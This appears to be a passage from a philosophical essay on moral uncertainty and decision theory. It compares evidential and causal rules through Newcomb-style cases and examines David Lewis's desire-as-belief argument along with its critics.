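Each of these observations goes with a way of calculating expected value. In evidential decision theory, the agent weights each state of the world by its credence in that state given the act:

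Evidential value of A = the sum, over states S, of Pr(S|A) × V(S and A)

In causal decision theory, the weight is the agent's credence that the state would hold if it did the act:

Causal value of A = the sum, over states S, of Pr(if the agent did A, S would hold) × V(S and A)

If the act can't affect whether state S holds, the causal weight is Pr(S). Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, says informally that an evidentialist chooses the act that would be the best news about the world, while a causalist chooses the act that does the most to improve it.

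Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential values are

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Both boxes: (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000

so an evidentialist takes one box. For the causal values, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. The agent can't change what the predictor did, so p is the same for both options:

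One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (p × $1,001,000) + ((1 − p) × $1,000) = (p × $1,000,000) + $1,000

Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so a causalist takes both.

An argument of this form is safe only if the agent has no influence over the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't make this mistake, because the predictor has already filled the boxes.

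Similar choices can arise without a predictor. Gallow mentions Calvinists, who believe that they can't affect whether they go to heaven. For a Calvinist, resisting a temptation is still evidence of being among the saved.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those who distinguish the two theories prefer the causal one. Evidentialists often reply that people who take one box end up richer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) answers with a game in which evidentialists end up poorer. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly plays Up or Down. A predictor who has foreseen the agent's plan then tries to guess how the coin landed. After heads, Up is clearly the better play. After tails, an evidentialist plays Down, because she expects 44 from it and only 34 from Up. But this plan lets the predictor work out how the coin landed, so after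 heads she gets 40 instead of a chance at 400, and she averages 42 overall. An agent who follows one of the causal theories always plays Up, so the predictor has to guess at random and the agent averages 127.

Weatherson doesn't take this to refute evidential decision theory. If the prize of 400 were instead less than 60, the evidentialist would have the higher average, even though that prize is irrelevant to what to do after tails, the only point where the two agents differ. He concludes that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to average winnings. Hero's perfect record with options like A is a similar kind of evidence, and we need some other reason to think she should act on it.

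### Two rules for moral doubt

In Hero's case, the states are moral possibilities: telling the wife is good, or it is not. We keep the simplification that good acts are worth 1 and bad acts 0. The evidential value of telling is then

(Pr(A°|A) × 1) + (Pr(not-A°|A) × 0) = Pr(A°|A)

For the causal value, we assume that Hero's breaking the confidence would not itself make it right to break it. The weights are then her plain credences:

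(Pr(A°) × 1) + (Pr(not-A°) × 0) = Pr(A°)

So evidential decision theory leads to the evidential rule, which favours A, and causal decision theory leads to the causal rule, which favours B. The response is the causal rule, because it compares how likely the options are to be good without supposing that Hero has chosen either.

It is harder than it looks to say exactly what A° means in a causal theory, and Weatherson admits that he has not worked out a good way to do it. Collins (1996) makes one proposal in *Supposition and Choice*. To evaluate an act, an agent supposes that it does the act and considers how good things would be. Collins holds that evidentialists and causalists differ only in how they do the supposing. Evidentialists discard every possibility in which the agent doesn't do the act and scale up the credences of the rest. Causalists use *imaging*, which moves the credence of each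 possibility in which the agent doesn't do the act to the most similar possibility in which it does.

Suppose again that Hero gives credence 0.2 to her doing A. The two methods then have the following results:

| Possibility | Credence now | After discarding | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does A, and it is good | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| She does A, and it is bad | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| She does not do A, but it would have been good | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
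| She does not do A, and it would have been bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the imaging column, the 0.3 has moved up to the first row and the 0.5 to the second. The credence that A is good is now 0.5, the same as Pr(A°) before we suppose anything. Collins proves that the two are always equal if we read A° as the proposition that things would be good if A were true. His proof supports reading the response as the causal rule, since "B is more likely to be good" naturally means that B would more probably be good if the agent did it.

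Imaging gives credence 0.5 to Hero's telling the wife and its being wrong, which can seem perverse, since Hero is certain this won't happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good example of why causalists suppose acts in this way. Even if someone standing at the edge of a cliff never jumps without a parachute, she should not think that if she jumped now, she would have one. Likewise, a causalist will say that although Hero never breaks a confidence unless it is right to do so, it doesn't follow that if she broke this one, it would be right.

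### Hope, advice and decision

Weatherson asks three questions about the case: what onlookers should hope Hero does, what they should advise her to do if she knows everything they know, and what she should do. Onlookers who go by moral probabilities should hope for A, but Weatherson thinks that what to hope for depends on what is really good.

Someone watching a friend face Newcomb's problem is in the same position. The onlooker should hope the friend takes one box, since that would almost certainly mean the friend is about to become a millionaire. It doesn't follow that the friend should take one box, because the onlooker's hope is about which world they are in, while the friend has to decide what to do in that world. A causalist can therefore consistently hope that the friend takes one box and think it rational to take both.

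Also, if Hero chose A because of her record, she would not be using her expertise. Pr(A°|A) is an average over all the reasons for which she might do A, weighted by how likely each reason is. It can equal 1 only if A is certain to be good whichever of those reasons she acts on. Suppose it does equal 1, but there would be real doubt about whether A is good if she did it because of her record. Then the observers must already be certain that she won't do it for that reason. If she starts to reason this way, she gives them grounds for revising the probability she is relying on.

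Weatherson doesn't say what the onlookers should advise, but the same considerations suggest an answer. If Hero tells the wife (A) because a friend said to, her doing so is no evidence that A is good. The friend's credence in A° should therefore stay at about 0.5, against 0.9 for B, so the friend should advise B unless Hero has formed her own view about the confidence. The friend can still hope that Hero ignores the advice, because she would presumably ignore it only if she saw that the wife ought to know.

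Weatherson leans towards the evidential rule. He adds that his intuitions may not count for much, because he rejects moral uncertaintism altogether and thinks that good people respond to what is actually right, not to their guesses about it. He also doesn't conclude from the awkward consequences of both rules that uncertaintism must be false. He is interested in the choice itself, which uncertaintists hadn't noticed they faced, and he uses it in his reply to Lewis's argument about desire and belief.

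### How close the comparison is

Hero's choice feels to Weatherson like Newcomb's problem, and in his summary of the Melbourne talk he calls cases of this kind "moral Newcomb problems". Hero's choice differs from Newcomb's problem in at least two important ways.

Newcomb's predictor can foresee a choice whatever the reasons behind it. If the agent takes one box because of an evidentialist calculation, the predictor will have foreseen that too, and the million will probably be there. Hero's record, by contrast, contains no choices she made by calculating from it, so it may be a poor guide to what such a choice would be evidence of.

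The other difference is that taking both boxes is better in every state, and neither of Hero's options is.

| Moral state | Value of A | Value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Only A is good | 1 | 0 | A |
| Only B is good | 0 | 1 | B |
| Neither is good | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A causalist therefore can't tell Hero that B is better whatever the moral truth is. B ranks higher only because Hero gives "only B is good" a probability 0.4 higher than "only A is good".

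A constructed example closer to Newcomb's problem has one option that is better in every moral state. Hero has agreed to campaign for the protection of fish. She can work unpaid (option A) or accept a small fee and give it to a neighbour in need (option B). She doesn't know whether fish have moral standing. The campaign will do 10 units of good if they do and none if they don't. The fee will do 1 unit of good either way. In her earlier campaigns, Hero usually worked unpaid when the cause was worthwhile and took the fee when it was not, even when she had this pattern in mind. Her credence that fish have moral standing is 0.9 given that she works unpaid and 0.2 given that she takes the fee.

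| | Fish have moral standing | Fish have no moral standing | Expected value given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: work unpaid | 10 | 0 | (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9 |
| B: take the fee | 11 | 1 | (0.2 × 11) + (0.8 × 1) = 3 |

An evidentialist who maximises expected value works unpaid, because the expected value of doing so is 9 and that of B is 3. But B is better by 1 in both states, so its causal value is higher by 1 however likely Hero thinks it is that fish have moral standing.

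Hero seems clearly right to take the fee. If she refuses it, the neighbour goes without help and the fish gain nothing. It would also be odd for her to hope that fish have moral standing just so that her campaign will have been worthwhile, since much suffering in the sea would then matter too. David Lewis complained that evidentialists try to manage the news, and the complaint fits this example well. A committed evidentialist can accept the result, as many accept taking one box. But anyone who prefers A in the original case only because it looks attractive there should hesitate to adopt the evidential rule in general.

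The original case still seems different because of what Hero would think after choosing. If she refuses the fee, she will think she should have taken it, but if she tells the wife, she will be certain that no other choice could have been better.

### Choices that support themselves

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist doesn't need to know how likely the agent is to take one box, because taking both is better in either state. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, points out that when no option is better in every state, the causal verdict can depend on the agent's credence about its own choice, as in Hero's case.

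As we saw at the start, if Pr(A) is 0.2 and Pr(A°) is 0.5, then Pr(A°|not-A) is 0.375. Now keep the two conditional credences fixed and let Pr(A) vary:

Pr(A°) = (Pr(A) × 1) + ((1 − Pr(A)) × 0.375) = 0.375 + (0.625 × Pr(A))

Assume also that Pr(B°) stays at 0.9 throughout.

| Hero's credence that she will do A | Pr(A°) | Pr(B°) | Choice under the causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |
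| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | B |
| 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.9 | A |

If Hero is more than 84 per cent confident that she will tell the wife, telling is more likely to be good. If she is nearly sure that she won't, urging the gambler to confess is more likely to be good. So expecting to make either choice supports making it, and which one the response requires may depend only on what she expects to do. She might wake up expecting to keep the secret, gradually become inclined to tell, and by the end of the day be required to do the opposite of what was required that morning, without having learned anything more about the gambler, his wife or the ethics of confidences.

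This is hard to accept. Podgorski discusses the view that an agent's credences about its own choices shouldn't decide what it ought to do, since it can make them true or false by choosing. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, go further and hold that an agent can't have credences about an act while deliberating about whether to do it. If they are right, Hero may have no settled value of Pr(A°) to use, because that value depends on Pr(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds instead that an agent may sensibly have credences about anything, including its own acts. It accepts that betting odds may be a bad measure of these credences, since betting on what one will do can affect what one does, just as a thermometer can slightly warm or cool the liquid it is in. But even if Hero has a definite credence about her own choice, it seems a poor reason for choosing.

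A test called *ratifiability* removes some of the dependence. Schwarz explains that an option is ratifiable if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Many causalists added this requirement to their theory in the early 1980s because a choice can reveal that another option would have been better. Richard Jeffrey, an evidentialist, had already proposed a version of it. In his version, the agent imagines having made a final decision and asks whether the chosen act still looks best.

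Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem, and taking the fee is the only one in the example about fish. Some choices have no ratifiable option. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper took from literature, a man can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting where people will be, is waiting for him in one of the two cities. If he decides on Damascus, he has reason to think Death is there and he would be safer in Aleppo. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think the reverse.

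Hero has the opposite problem, because both of her options are ratifiable. If she settles on A, her credence will be 1 that A is good and 0.9 that B is. If she settles on B, her credence will be 0.375 that A is good and still 0.9 that B is, assuming that choosing B tells her no more about A than not choosing A in some other way would. Either decision looks right once she has made it, so the test doesn't help her choose.

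Causalists disagree about what to do when both options pass. Weatherson lists four positions in the recent literature, and they have different results for Hero:

- Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would compare how good each option looks once the agent has chosen it. Hero should do A, by 1 to 0.9, as under the evidential rule.
- Ralph Wedgwood, Podgorski and others would compare how far each option beats the alternative once the agent has chosen it. A beats B by 0.1, and B beats A by 0.525, so Hero should do B.
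- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco would permit either.
- James Joyce would let the answer depend on how likely Hero thinks each choice is when she begins to deliberate.

Podgorski uses another case about boxes to support comparing margins. If a predictor expected the agent to take box A, she put $10,000 in it and nothing in box B. If she expected the agent to take box B, she paid a million dollars into the agent's bank account yesterday and put $1,000 in B and nothing in A. An evidentialist takes B, because doing so is good evidence that the million is already in the account. But taking B gains at most $1,000 over taking A, while taking A can gain $10,000 over taking B. It is therefore reasonable to prefer A, and the same kind of comparison favours B for Hero. Podgorski acknowledges that some philosophers think it rational to take either box, and that one could modify his proposal to agree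 with them.

So a causalist can recommend A, recommend B, or favor neither, and the causal rule in the response is only one of several causal views. Someone can therefore accept causal decision theory because of Newcomb's problem without accepting that Hero should do B.

### Knowing one's own reasons

Some evidentialists think the two theories don't conflict. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent in Newcomb's problem knows its own beliefs and desires, which are what the predictor relied on. Once the agent has taken them into account, its choice adds no evidence about what is in the box, just as someone who has read a barometer learns nothing more about the weather from a friend who has read the same one. The million is then equally likely to be there whichever option the agent chooses, so the evidentialist takes both boxes. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because it assumes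 that the agent can feel whatever connects its choice with the prediction, as one can feel a tickle.

The idea has a natural application to Hero. Presumably her choices track what is right because she feels a strong conviction when a confidence ought to be broken. Suppose she tells the wife if and only if she feels it. She can then check whether she does before choosing:

- If she feels the conviction, her credence in A° becomes 1, whichever option she goes on to choose. Both rules favour A.
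- If she doesn't feel it, her credence in A° becomes 0.375, and choosing A anyway gives her no reason to raise it. Both rules favour B.

The two rules recommend different acts only while Hero doesn't know what she thinks about keeping the confidence. This also explains why it is so odd for her to use her own choice as evidence of her moral judgement, since she can usually find out what that judgement is without first breaking a promise.

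The tickle defence has limits. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires or don't choose on the basis of them, and a theory of rational choice should apply to those agents too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they lead to its choice. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues for the tickle defence by modelling deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps updating on its own inclinations. He calls his proposal modest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says the two theories may still conflict if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

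Hero could be such an agent. People with practised judgement often respond to things they can't name, and those who have watched Hero for years may understand her choices better than she does. If she feels no inclination beforehand and her choice is the only sign of what she has noticed, the choice gives evidence that introspection can't. The rules then really do conflict, but her case is unusual, because most people who are good at a kind of moral decision have at least some sense of which way they are inclined before they act.

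### Doubt about decision theory itself

An agent unsure whether to be an evidentialist or a causalist might try to allow for both. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that an altruist who does this should usually act as an evidentialist. Their main example, Moral Newcomb, shares only its name with Weatherson's moral Newcomb problems. One box certainly contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. The agent is certain about what is good, since each dose saves a life, but unsure which decision theory is correct.

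They start from the claim that the agent should hedge, weighing both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. They support this with two cases. In the first, the certain box contains only a stick of gum and the uncertain one a million doses. Most people would leave the gum, since a causalist thinks that taking it gains almost nothing and an evidentialist thinks that it risks a million lives. In the second, the certain box contains a million doses, and the predictor's reward for taking only the other box is a million doses and some gum. Most people would take both boxes. Causalists and evidentialists disagree in the same way in both cases, so the difference in our reactions seems to come from the stakes.

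In Moral Newcomb, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidentialist expects to save 9.9 lives with one box and 1.1 with both, a difference of 8.8. A causalist expects to save one more life by taking both. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of causal decision theory should still take both if it considers only the lives in those boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1.

MacAskill and colleagues then add that the universe is probably very large, and that many people now or in the future may reason much as this agent does and face similar choices. If the agent takes one box, that is evidence that they will too. This raises the number of lives at stake for an evidentialist but not for a causalist, because the agent has no effect on what the others do. If the agent's choice makes each of the others just 1 percentage point more likely to take one box, 1,025 of them are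 enough to make one box the better hedge, even at 1 per cent credence in evidential decision theory.

The wager depends on several claims that one could reject. There might be people whose choices tend to be the opposite of the agent's, although MacAskill and colleagues think it would be surprising if they were as common as people who choose as the agent does. An infinite universe makes the totals difficult to compare. MacAskill and colleagues also admit that an agent unsure which decision theory to follow should presumably be unsure how to hedge, then unsure how to deal with that doubt, and so on. They have no solution to this regress and assume that one exists.

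Hero could try the same strategy. A is ahead by 0.1 under the evidential rule, and B is ahead by 0.4 under the causal rule with her initial credences. If she weights these differences by her credence in each theory, she should do A only if her credence in the evidential theory is above 80 per cent. If she were evenly divided between the theories, A would be the better hedge only if there were more than three other people with her expertise, each certain to choose as she does in a similar case. But Hero earned her record by judging case by case whether she ought to keep a confidence. If she told the wife because of the wager, she would once again not be using the judgement that makes her choices informative. Moral Newcomb doesn't have this problem, because its predictor can foresee a choice made because of the wager as easily as any other.

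## Whether desire can match belief in goodness

Under both the causal rule and the evidential rule, Hero ranks her options by a probability that they are good. We have assumed that a rational agent can do this and keep doing it as it learns more. David Lewis argued that it can't if the probability is the plain one, Pr(A°). If he is right, an agent that cared only about doing good, and valued each option exactly as much as it believed the option to be good, would break the ordinary rules of decision theory. That would be a worse problem for the response than a doubtful verdict in one unusual case.

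### Lewis's target

Lewis set out the argument in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and simplified it in *Desire as Belief II* (1996). He was defending a view of motivation he took from David Hume. On this view, people act to serve their desires in light of their beliefs, and someone without desires would have no motive to do one thing rather than another. Beliefs alone therefore don't determine desires. Two people could agree about everything and still want different things, without either being irrational.

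Lewis's opponent thinks that some beliefs do fix desires. If you believe that it would be good to help an old lady across the street, you will want to help her, or at least you must want to if you are rational. Belief and desire both come in degrees, so Lewis expressed this view as an equation, the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = Pr(A°)

V(A) is how much the agent values or desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the thesis, a rational agent desires A exactly to the degree that it believes A is good.

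Weatherson points out that Lewis attacked two claims without clearly separating them. The first is that a single state of mind, such as the judgement that helping is good, is both a belief and a desire. The second is that it is irrational to have the belief without the desire. Only the second claim matters for the response.

A defender of the response doesn't have to reject Hume's view, because the first premise already gives the agent a desire to do good. But the equation seems to describe this agent. If the agent cares about nothing else, and good things are worth 1 and bad things 0, it should presumably value an option at the probability that the option is good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, make a similar point about people who don't believe in objective goodness. Such a person can read A° as "A would satisfy my considered desires". If Lewis's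 argument works, even a perfectly rational person couldn't keep her desires in line with her beliefs about what would satisfy them.

### The proof of independence

Weatherson's slides contain a short version of the proof. Let w stand for a possibility described fully enough to settle everything relevant to the decision, including what is good. V and Pr are the agent's values and credences now, and V′ and Pr′ are its values and credences after it learns that A is true. Besides the thesis itself, the proof has three assumptions:

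- *Additivity.* V(A) is the sum, over all possibilities w, of V(w) × Pr(w|A). In other words, the value of A is an average of the values of the ways in which A might come true, weighted by how likely each is given A.
- *Invariance.* V′(w) = V(w). Learning A doesn't change the value of a fully described possibility.
- *Conditionalisation.* Pr′(X) = Pr(X|A). On learning A, the agent adopts its old credences conditional on A.

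The proof then goes as follows:

1. Pr(A°) = V(A), by the desire-as-belief thesis.
2. V(A) = the sum of V(w) × Pr(w|A), by additivity.
3. This equals the sum of V′(w) × Pr(w|A), by invariance.
4. This equals the sum of V′(w) × Pr′(w|A), by conditionalisation, because supposing A makes no further difference to an agent that has already learned A.
5. This equals V′(A), by additivity for the new values and credences.
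6. V′(A) = Pr′(A°), by the desire-as-belief thesis, which must still hold after the agent has learned something.
7. Pr′(A°) = Pr(A°|A), by conditionalisation.

Putting the first and last lines together gives

Pr(A°|A) = Pr(A°)

so A and A° are probabilistically independent. Whether A happens can never be evidence about whether A is good.

Lewis defended invariance by imagining that pain is the only good thing and that we are all about to suffer terribly for ever. He said this would be good, because the description of the case includes the assumption that pain is good. He actually believes that pain is bad, so he gives the case almost no credence, but that belief doesn't change the value of the case as described.

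Independence is already hard to believe. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller imagines that John only comes to parties when he is in a good mood, and that his good mood will make the party a success. John's arrival is then evidence that it is good that he came. Weatherson's example is someone whose moral judgement we trust. If she decides to do A, we have reason to think A is good, and if we learn that A is good, we have reason to expect her to do it. Hero's judgement about confidences can be trusted in this way. Her Pr(A°) is 0.5 and her Pr(A°|A) is 1, so if Lewis's proof is sound and the thesis is true, her credences are impossible.

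In Lewis's 1988 example, Frederic learns that Stanley has deceived some pirates by claiming to be an orphan. Frederic now thinks the pirates will probably find out and be angry. He is also more confident than before that their anger would be good, since Stanley deserves it. Lewis showed that under the thesis, no discovery can change both how likely an agent thinks something is and how much the agent desires it.

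### Learning "A or A°"

Lewis also argues that an agent whose credences happen to make A and A° independent would soon lose that independence. Suppose the agent gives each proposition a credence of 0.5, so that each of the four combinations has a credence of 1/4. It then learns that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the last combination in the table, and conditionalisation divides that combination's credence equally among the other three.

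| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true but not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent's credence in A° has risen to 2/3. But the two possibilities in which A is true are still equally likely, so Pr(A°|A) is still 0.5. If the values of the possibilities haven't changed, V(A) is also still 0.5, by additivity. The agent is more confident that A is good but desires it only as much as before.

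Weakening the thesis to say that desire is nearly equal, or proportional, to belief in goodness wouldn't help much. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap between the two credences can be large and that either can be the higher one, so Lewis's argument also works against these weaker claims.

Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi strengthened the result in their 1995 paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*. They concluded that an agent that satisfies the thesis must either have no real doubts or not care which possibility comes true.

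We can get a similar result by generalising the example. Let a be the agent's credence in A and x its credence in A°, and suppose that the two are independent. After the agent learns "A or A°", its credence in A° is

x / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − x))

while Pr(A°|A) is still x. The two are equal only if a is 1 or x is 0 or 1. So if the agent is in doubt about A, it must be certain whether A is good, and V(A) must be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Now suppose the agent takes three possibilities seriously, and one of them is worth 1 and another 0. It is in doubt about whether one of those two will come true. But by additivity, the value of "one of those two will come true" is somewhere between 0 and 1, which we have just excluded. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to give all the possibilities the same value.

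One could object that nobody ever learns "A or A°" and nothing more. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this is the natural place to resist Lewis. An agent can revise its beliefs by conditionalisation even if some propositions can't be learned on their own. Weatherson also finds the assumption implausible, but he doesn't think rejecting it saves the thesis, because the proof of independence only requires the agent to learn A. Hero's friends, for example, could certainly learn that she has told the wife.

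### Weatherson's diagnosis

Weatherson once thought that Lewis had shown moral uncertaintism to be incoherent. He now thinks that no uncertaintist accepts all of Lewis's premises.

An evidentialist accepts additivity, since it is the way evidential decision theory calculates value. But she has no reason to accept V(A) = Pr(A°). Under our simplification, her equation is

V(A) = Pr(A°|A)

Hero's case gives her an independent reason to reject the plain equation, because it ranks B above A.

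A causalist wants to rank Hero's options by Pr(A°) and Pr(B°), but he rejects additivity because it uses the weights that favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. So the thesis belongs to causal decision theory and additivity to evidential decision theory, and the proof shows only that one can't hold both.

Lewis is a possible exception, since he was a causalist who used additivity. Hájek and Pettit explain that he wanted to use causal decision theory to judge which act is worth choosing and evidential decision theory to measure how desirable a state of affairs is. Winning a million dollars is highly desirable, even for an agent who can't bring it about by taking one box. Williams finds this separation a little odd, since it allows an agent to desire A, all things considered, and be able to make A true, yet rationally make it false.

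But Weatherson's diagnosis survives even if we separate desirability from choice. The desirability of Hero telling the wife, in the sense of how welcome the news would be, is Pr(A°|A), just as it was for onlookers deciding what to hope for. To decide whether Hero should choose to tell her, a causalist will use Pr(A°), but then he isn't using additivity. Lewis's proof would refute an anti-Humean who insisted that the desirability of A, measured by additivity, always equals Pr(A°). A defender of the response needn't say this, because the response is about what to choose.

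### The conditional equation

Huw Price had already proposed V(A) = Pr(A°|A) in 1989, in reply to Lewis's first paper. In his example, he is the only heir of his Aunt Agatha and cares only about money, so he thinks her death next year would be good if and only if she dies rich. She will be rich unless there is a recession. She has also said she would hate to die when the markets are down and will try to stay alive if they are.

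Suppose, using our own figures, that there is an even chance of a recession, and that Agatha will die with probability 0.1 if there is one and 0.3 if there isn't. The unconditional credence that her death would be good is 0.5. But her death would be evidence against a recession. Given that she dies, the probability that she dies rich is 0.15 / 0.2, or 0.75. Price should therefore value the news of her death at 0.75.

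Lewis did not claim to have refuted this equation. In 1996 he restated the desire-as-belief thesis as two claims, the conditional equation and independence, and blamed independence for the contradiction. According to Campbell, his complaint about the conditional equation was that one can rewrite it as

V(A) = Pr(G|A)

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then have the same ultimate aim, and those with the same credences would want the same things. Lewis had been looking for a more moderate opponent, who thinks that beliefs fix desires but allows equally rational and well-informed people to want different things. He called Price's view "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell answers that G might be a different proposition for each agent. For our purposes it doesn't matter who is right. The agent in the response wants to do good,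 and it is no objection to its way of valuing options that other agents might have the same aim.

Piller has two objections that would matter. The first is about people who believe that everything good happens and nothing else does. If they think A is as likely as not, it seems they should have credence 1/2 that A is good. But under the conditional equation they value both A and not-A at 1, and Piller concludes that they believe both to be good. This doesn't follow, because the first value is conditional on A and the second on not-A. These people think that whichever happens will be good, so they have no reason to prefer either piece of news.

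His second objection is more instructive. It is good that you are happy, so it is good that you are happy and two plus two is four. But it is neither good nor bad that two plus two is four, whether you are happy or not. These judgements conflict under the conditional equation, which implies that once you know you are happy, the fact that two plus two is four is exactly as valuable as the fact that you are happy and two plus two is four.

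Weatherson's definition of A° avoids the conflict. In his evidential model, A° is true unless A is true and the outcome as a whole is not good. Given A, A° is therefore true exactly when the outcome is good. The probability of that is the same whether you describe the outcome as "two plus two is four" or "you are happy and two plus two is four". The drawback is that "A is good" is no longer a claim about what A itself contributes.

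A causalist couldn't use the same definition. A° would be true in every possibility where A is false, so an agent that was almost certain not to do A would have to be almost certain that A is good. The causal rule would then give the agent a strong reason to do things merely because it was unlikely to do them.

### Lewis's proof without additivity

If causalists escape Lewis's proof only by rejecting additivity, a version of the proof that uses causal weights would still threaten them. Williams tries to construct one. Causalists replace Pr(w|A) with the credence that w would come about if the agent did A. However one calculates these credences, supposing the same act twice should have the same effect as supposing it once. This is enough for an argument parallel to the seven steps above, which concludes that the credence in A° on the causal supposition that the agent does A must equal the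 plain credence in A°.

Whether this is a problem depends on how the agent supposes that it performs an act. Under one version of causal decision theory, the agent considers several hypotheses about what depends causally on its act, conditionalises on the act within each hypothesis, and then averages the results. If it is certain which hypothesis is true, supposing A is the same as conditionalising on A. Lewis's independence result then applies again, and learning "A or A°" causes the same trouble as before. Williams gives a similar argument for a version based on objective chances.

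Under imaging, by contrast, the two credences are always equal if A° means that things would be good if A were true. Williams accepts that this makes the thesis consistent, but he thinks imaging leads to bad choices. Imagine a game in which you toss a fair coin an enormous number of times. If it lands heads every time, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you don't play, you get one sweet. On some theories of conditionals, you can be certain that if you played, the coin wouldn't land heads every time. Imaging would then give no weight to hell, so according to imaging you should play for the extra sweet.

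Even if Williams is right about this game, his argument is less of a threat when the doubts are purely moral. We have assumed that whether it is good to tell the wife doesn't depend causally on whether Hero tells her. Since Hero cares whether telling is good, a complete hypothesis about what does and doesn't depend on her act should include this. If she were certain which hypothesis is true, she would have no moral doubt left, so her credence in A° would be 0 or 1 and learning "A or A°" would cause no problem. It is also hard to see what it would mean for a moral principle to have an objective chance of 0.3. A defender of the response can accept Williams's argument when an act's goodness depends on a coin toss, but deny that it applies to Hero.

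### Goodness that depends on the agent's state of mind

Some of Lewis's other critics keep the plain equation but change what A° means. In Lewis's version, for each A there is one proposition A° such that every rational agent's desire for A matches its credence in A°. Hájek and Pettit suggest letting A° vary with the agent's credences and values. In the example above, the credence in the old A° rose to 2/3 while V(A) stayed at 0.5. On their proposal, a different proposition with a credence of 0.5 could then serve as A°.

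Lewis had seen this possibility, but objected that it is too easy to find some proposition or other with the right credence, and that we would have no reason to think it is the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that several respectable theories of ethics give us a reason to let A° vary. According to the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, for example, "A is good" means "I approve of A", so it expresses a different proposition when a different person says it. A familiar objection to subjectivism is that if I say A is good and you say it is not, we are each reporting our own attitudes and don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can still treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

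Their other example is the view that an act is right if it maximises expected goodness according to the agent's own credences. What is right then changes with those credences, so Lewis's argument doesn't apply. This may be a good account of what an agent subjectively ought to do, but it would change the response considerably. Hero's question about how likely it is that telling the wife is right would be about her own credences and what follows from them. She might know the answer and still be unsure whether a friend's confidence matters more than his family's savings.

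Piller reaches a similar position. He is convinced that something is wrong with Lewis's argument because it proves too much. If no belief about what is good can rationally require a desire, then neither can an egoist's belief that something is good for her, or the belief that an option has the highest expected utility. Someone who deliberated and concluded that an option was best would never be rationally required to want it. Aiming only at what is good enough wouldn't help, since Lewis's argument would apply equally to beliefs about that.

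This is a good reason for suspecting the argument, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. Piller answers that degrees of goodness are themselves expectations. He compares them with beliefs about one's own beliefs. If new evidence raises your credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.7, you can go from being certain that your credence is 0.5 to being certain that it is 0.7. This doesn't violate conditionalisation, because what your belief is about has changed. Likewise, the degree to which A is good can change when the evidence does, much as a lottery ticket becomes more valuable when it is declared the winner.

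Piller's solution may well save the anti-Humean position, but very little of the response remains if we accept it. If the degree to which A is good is just its expected goodness according to the agent, an agent that knows its own beliefs is never unsure how good A is. It doesn't need a probability that A is good, because the expectation already includes all its doubts. Piller allows that the probabilities might be objective, in which case the agent could be wrong about the expectation, but this isn't Hero's kind of doubt either.

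Campbell argues that Lewis contradicts himself. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that a good state of affairs obtains, so under the thesis V(H) is 1, and V(not-H) is 0. By additivity, the value of a tautology (something true in every possibility) is then Pr(H). Campbell next supposes that the agent learns A, which by invariance doesn't change V(A), and concludes that V(A) = Pr(H|A). Combined with the thesis, this gives

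Pr(A°) = Pr(H|A)

So the credence in A° is a conditional credence. Lewis's table treats A and A° as separate propositions that can be true or false in any combination, and Campbell says that anyone who believes the thesis should never have accepted the table.

One difficulty with this is that Lewis argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a given conditional credence, so there may be no proposition for A° to be. Campbell acknowledges this, but replies that the argument against A° would differ from the one Lewis used and would be controversial. A second difficulty is that Campbell's equation excludes Hero's case. Observers who are certain that the outcome is good if she tells the wife would have to give A° a credence of 1, so they couldn't begin at 0.5. The causal and evidential rules would then always agree, and the response would support A. It is more natural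 to think that the observers' two credences are both reasonable answers to different questions.

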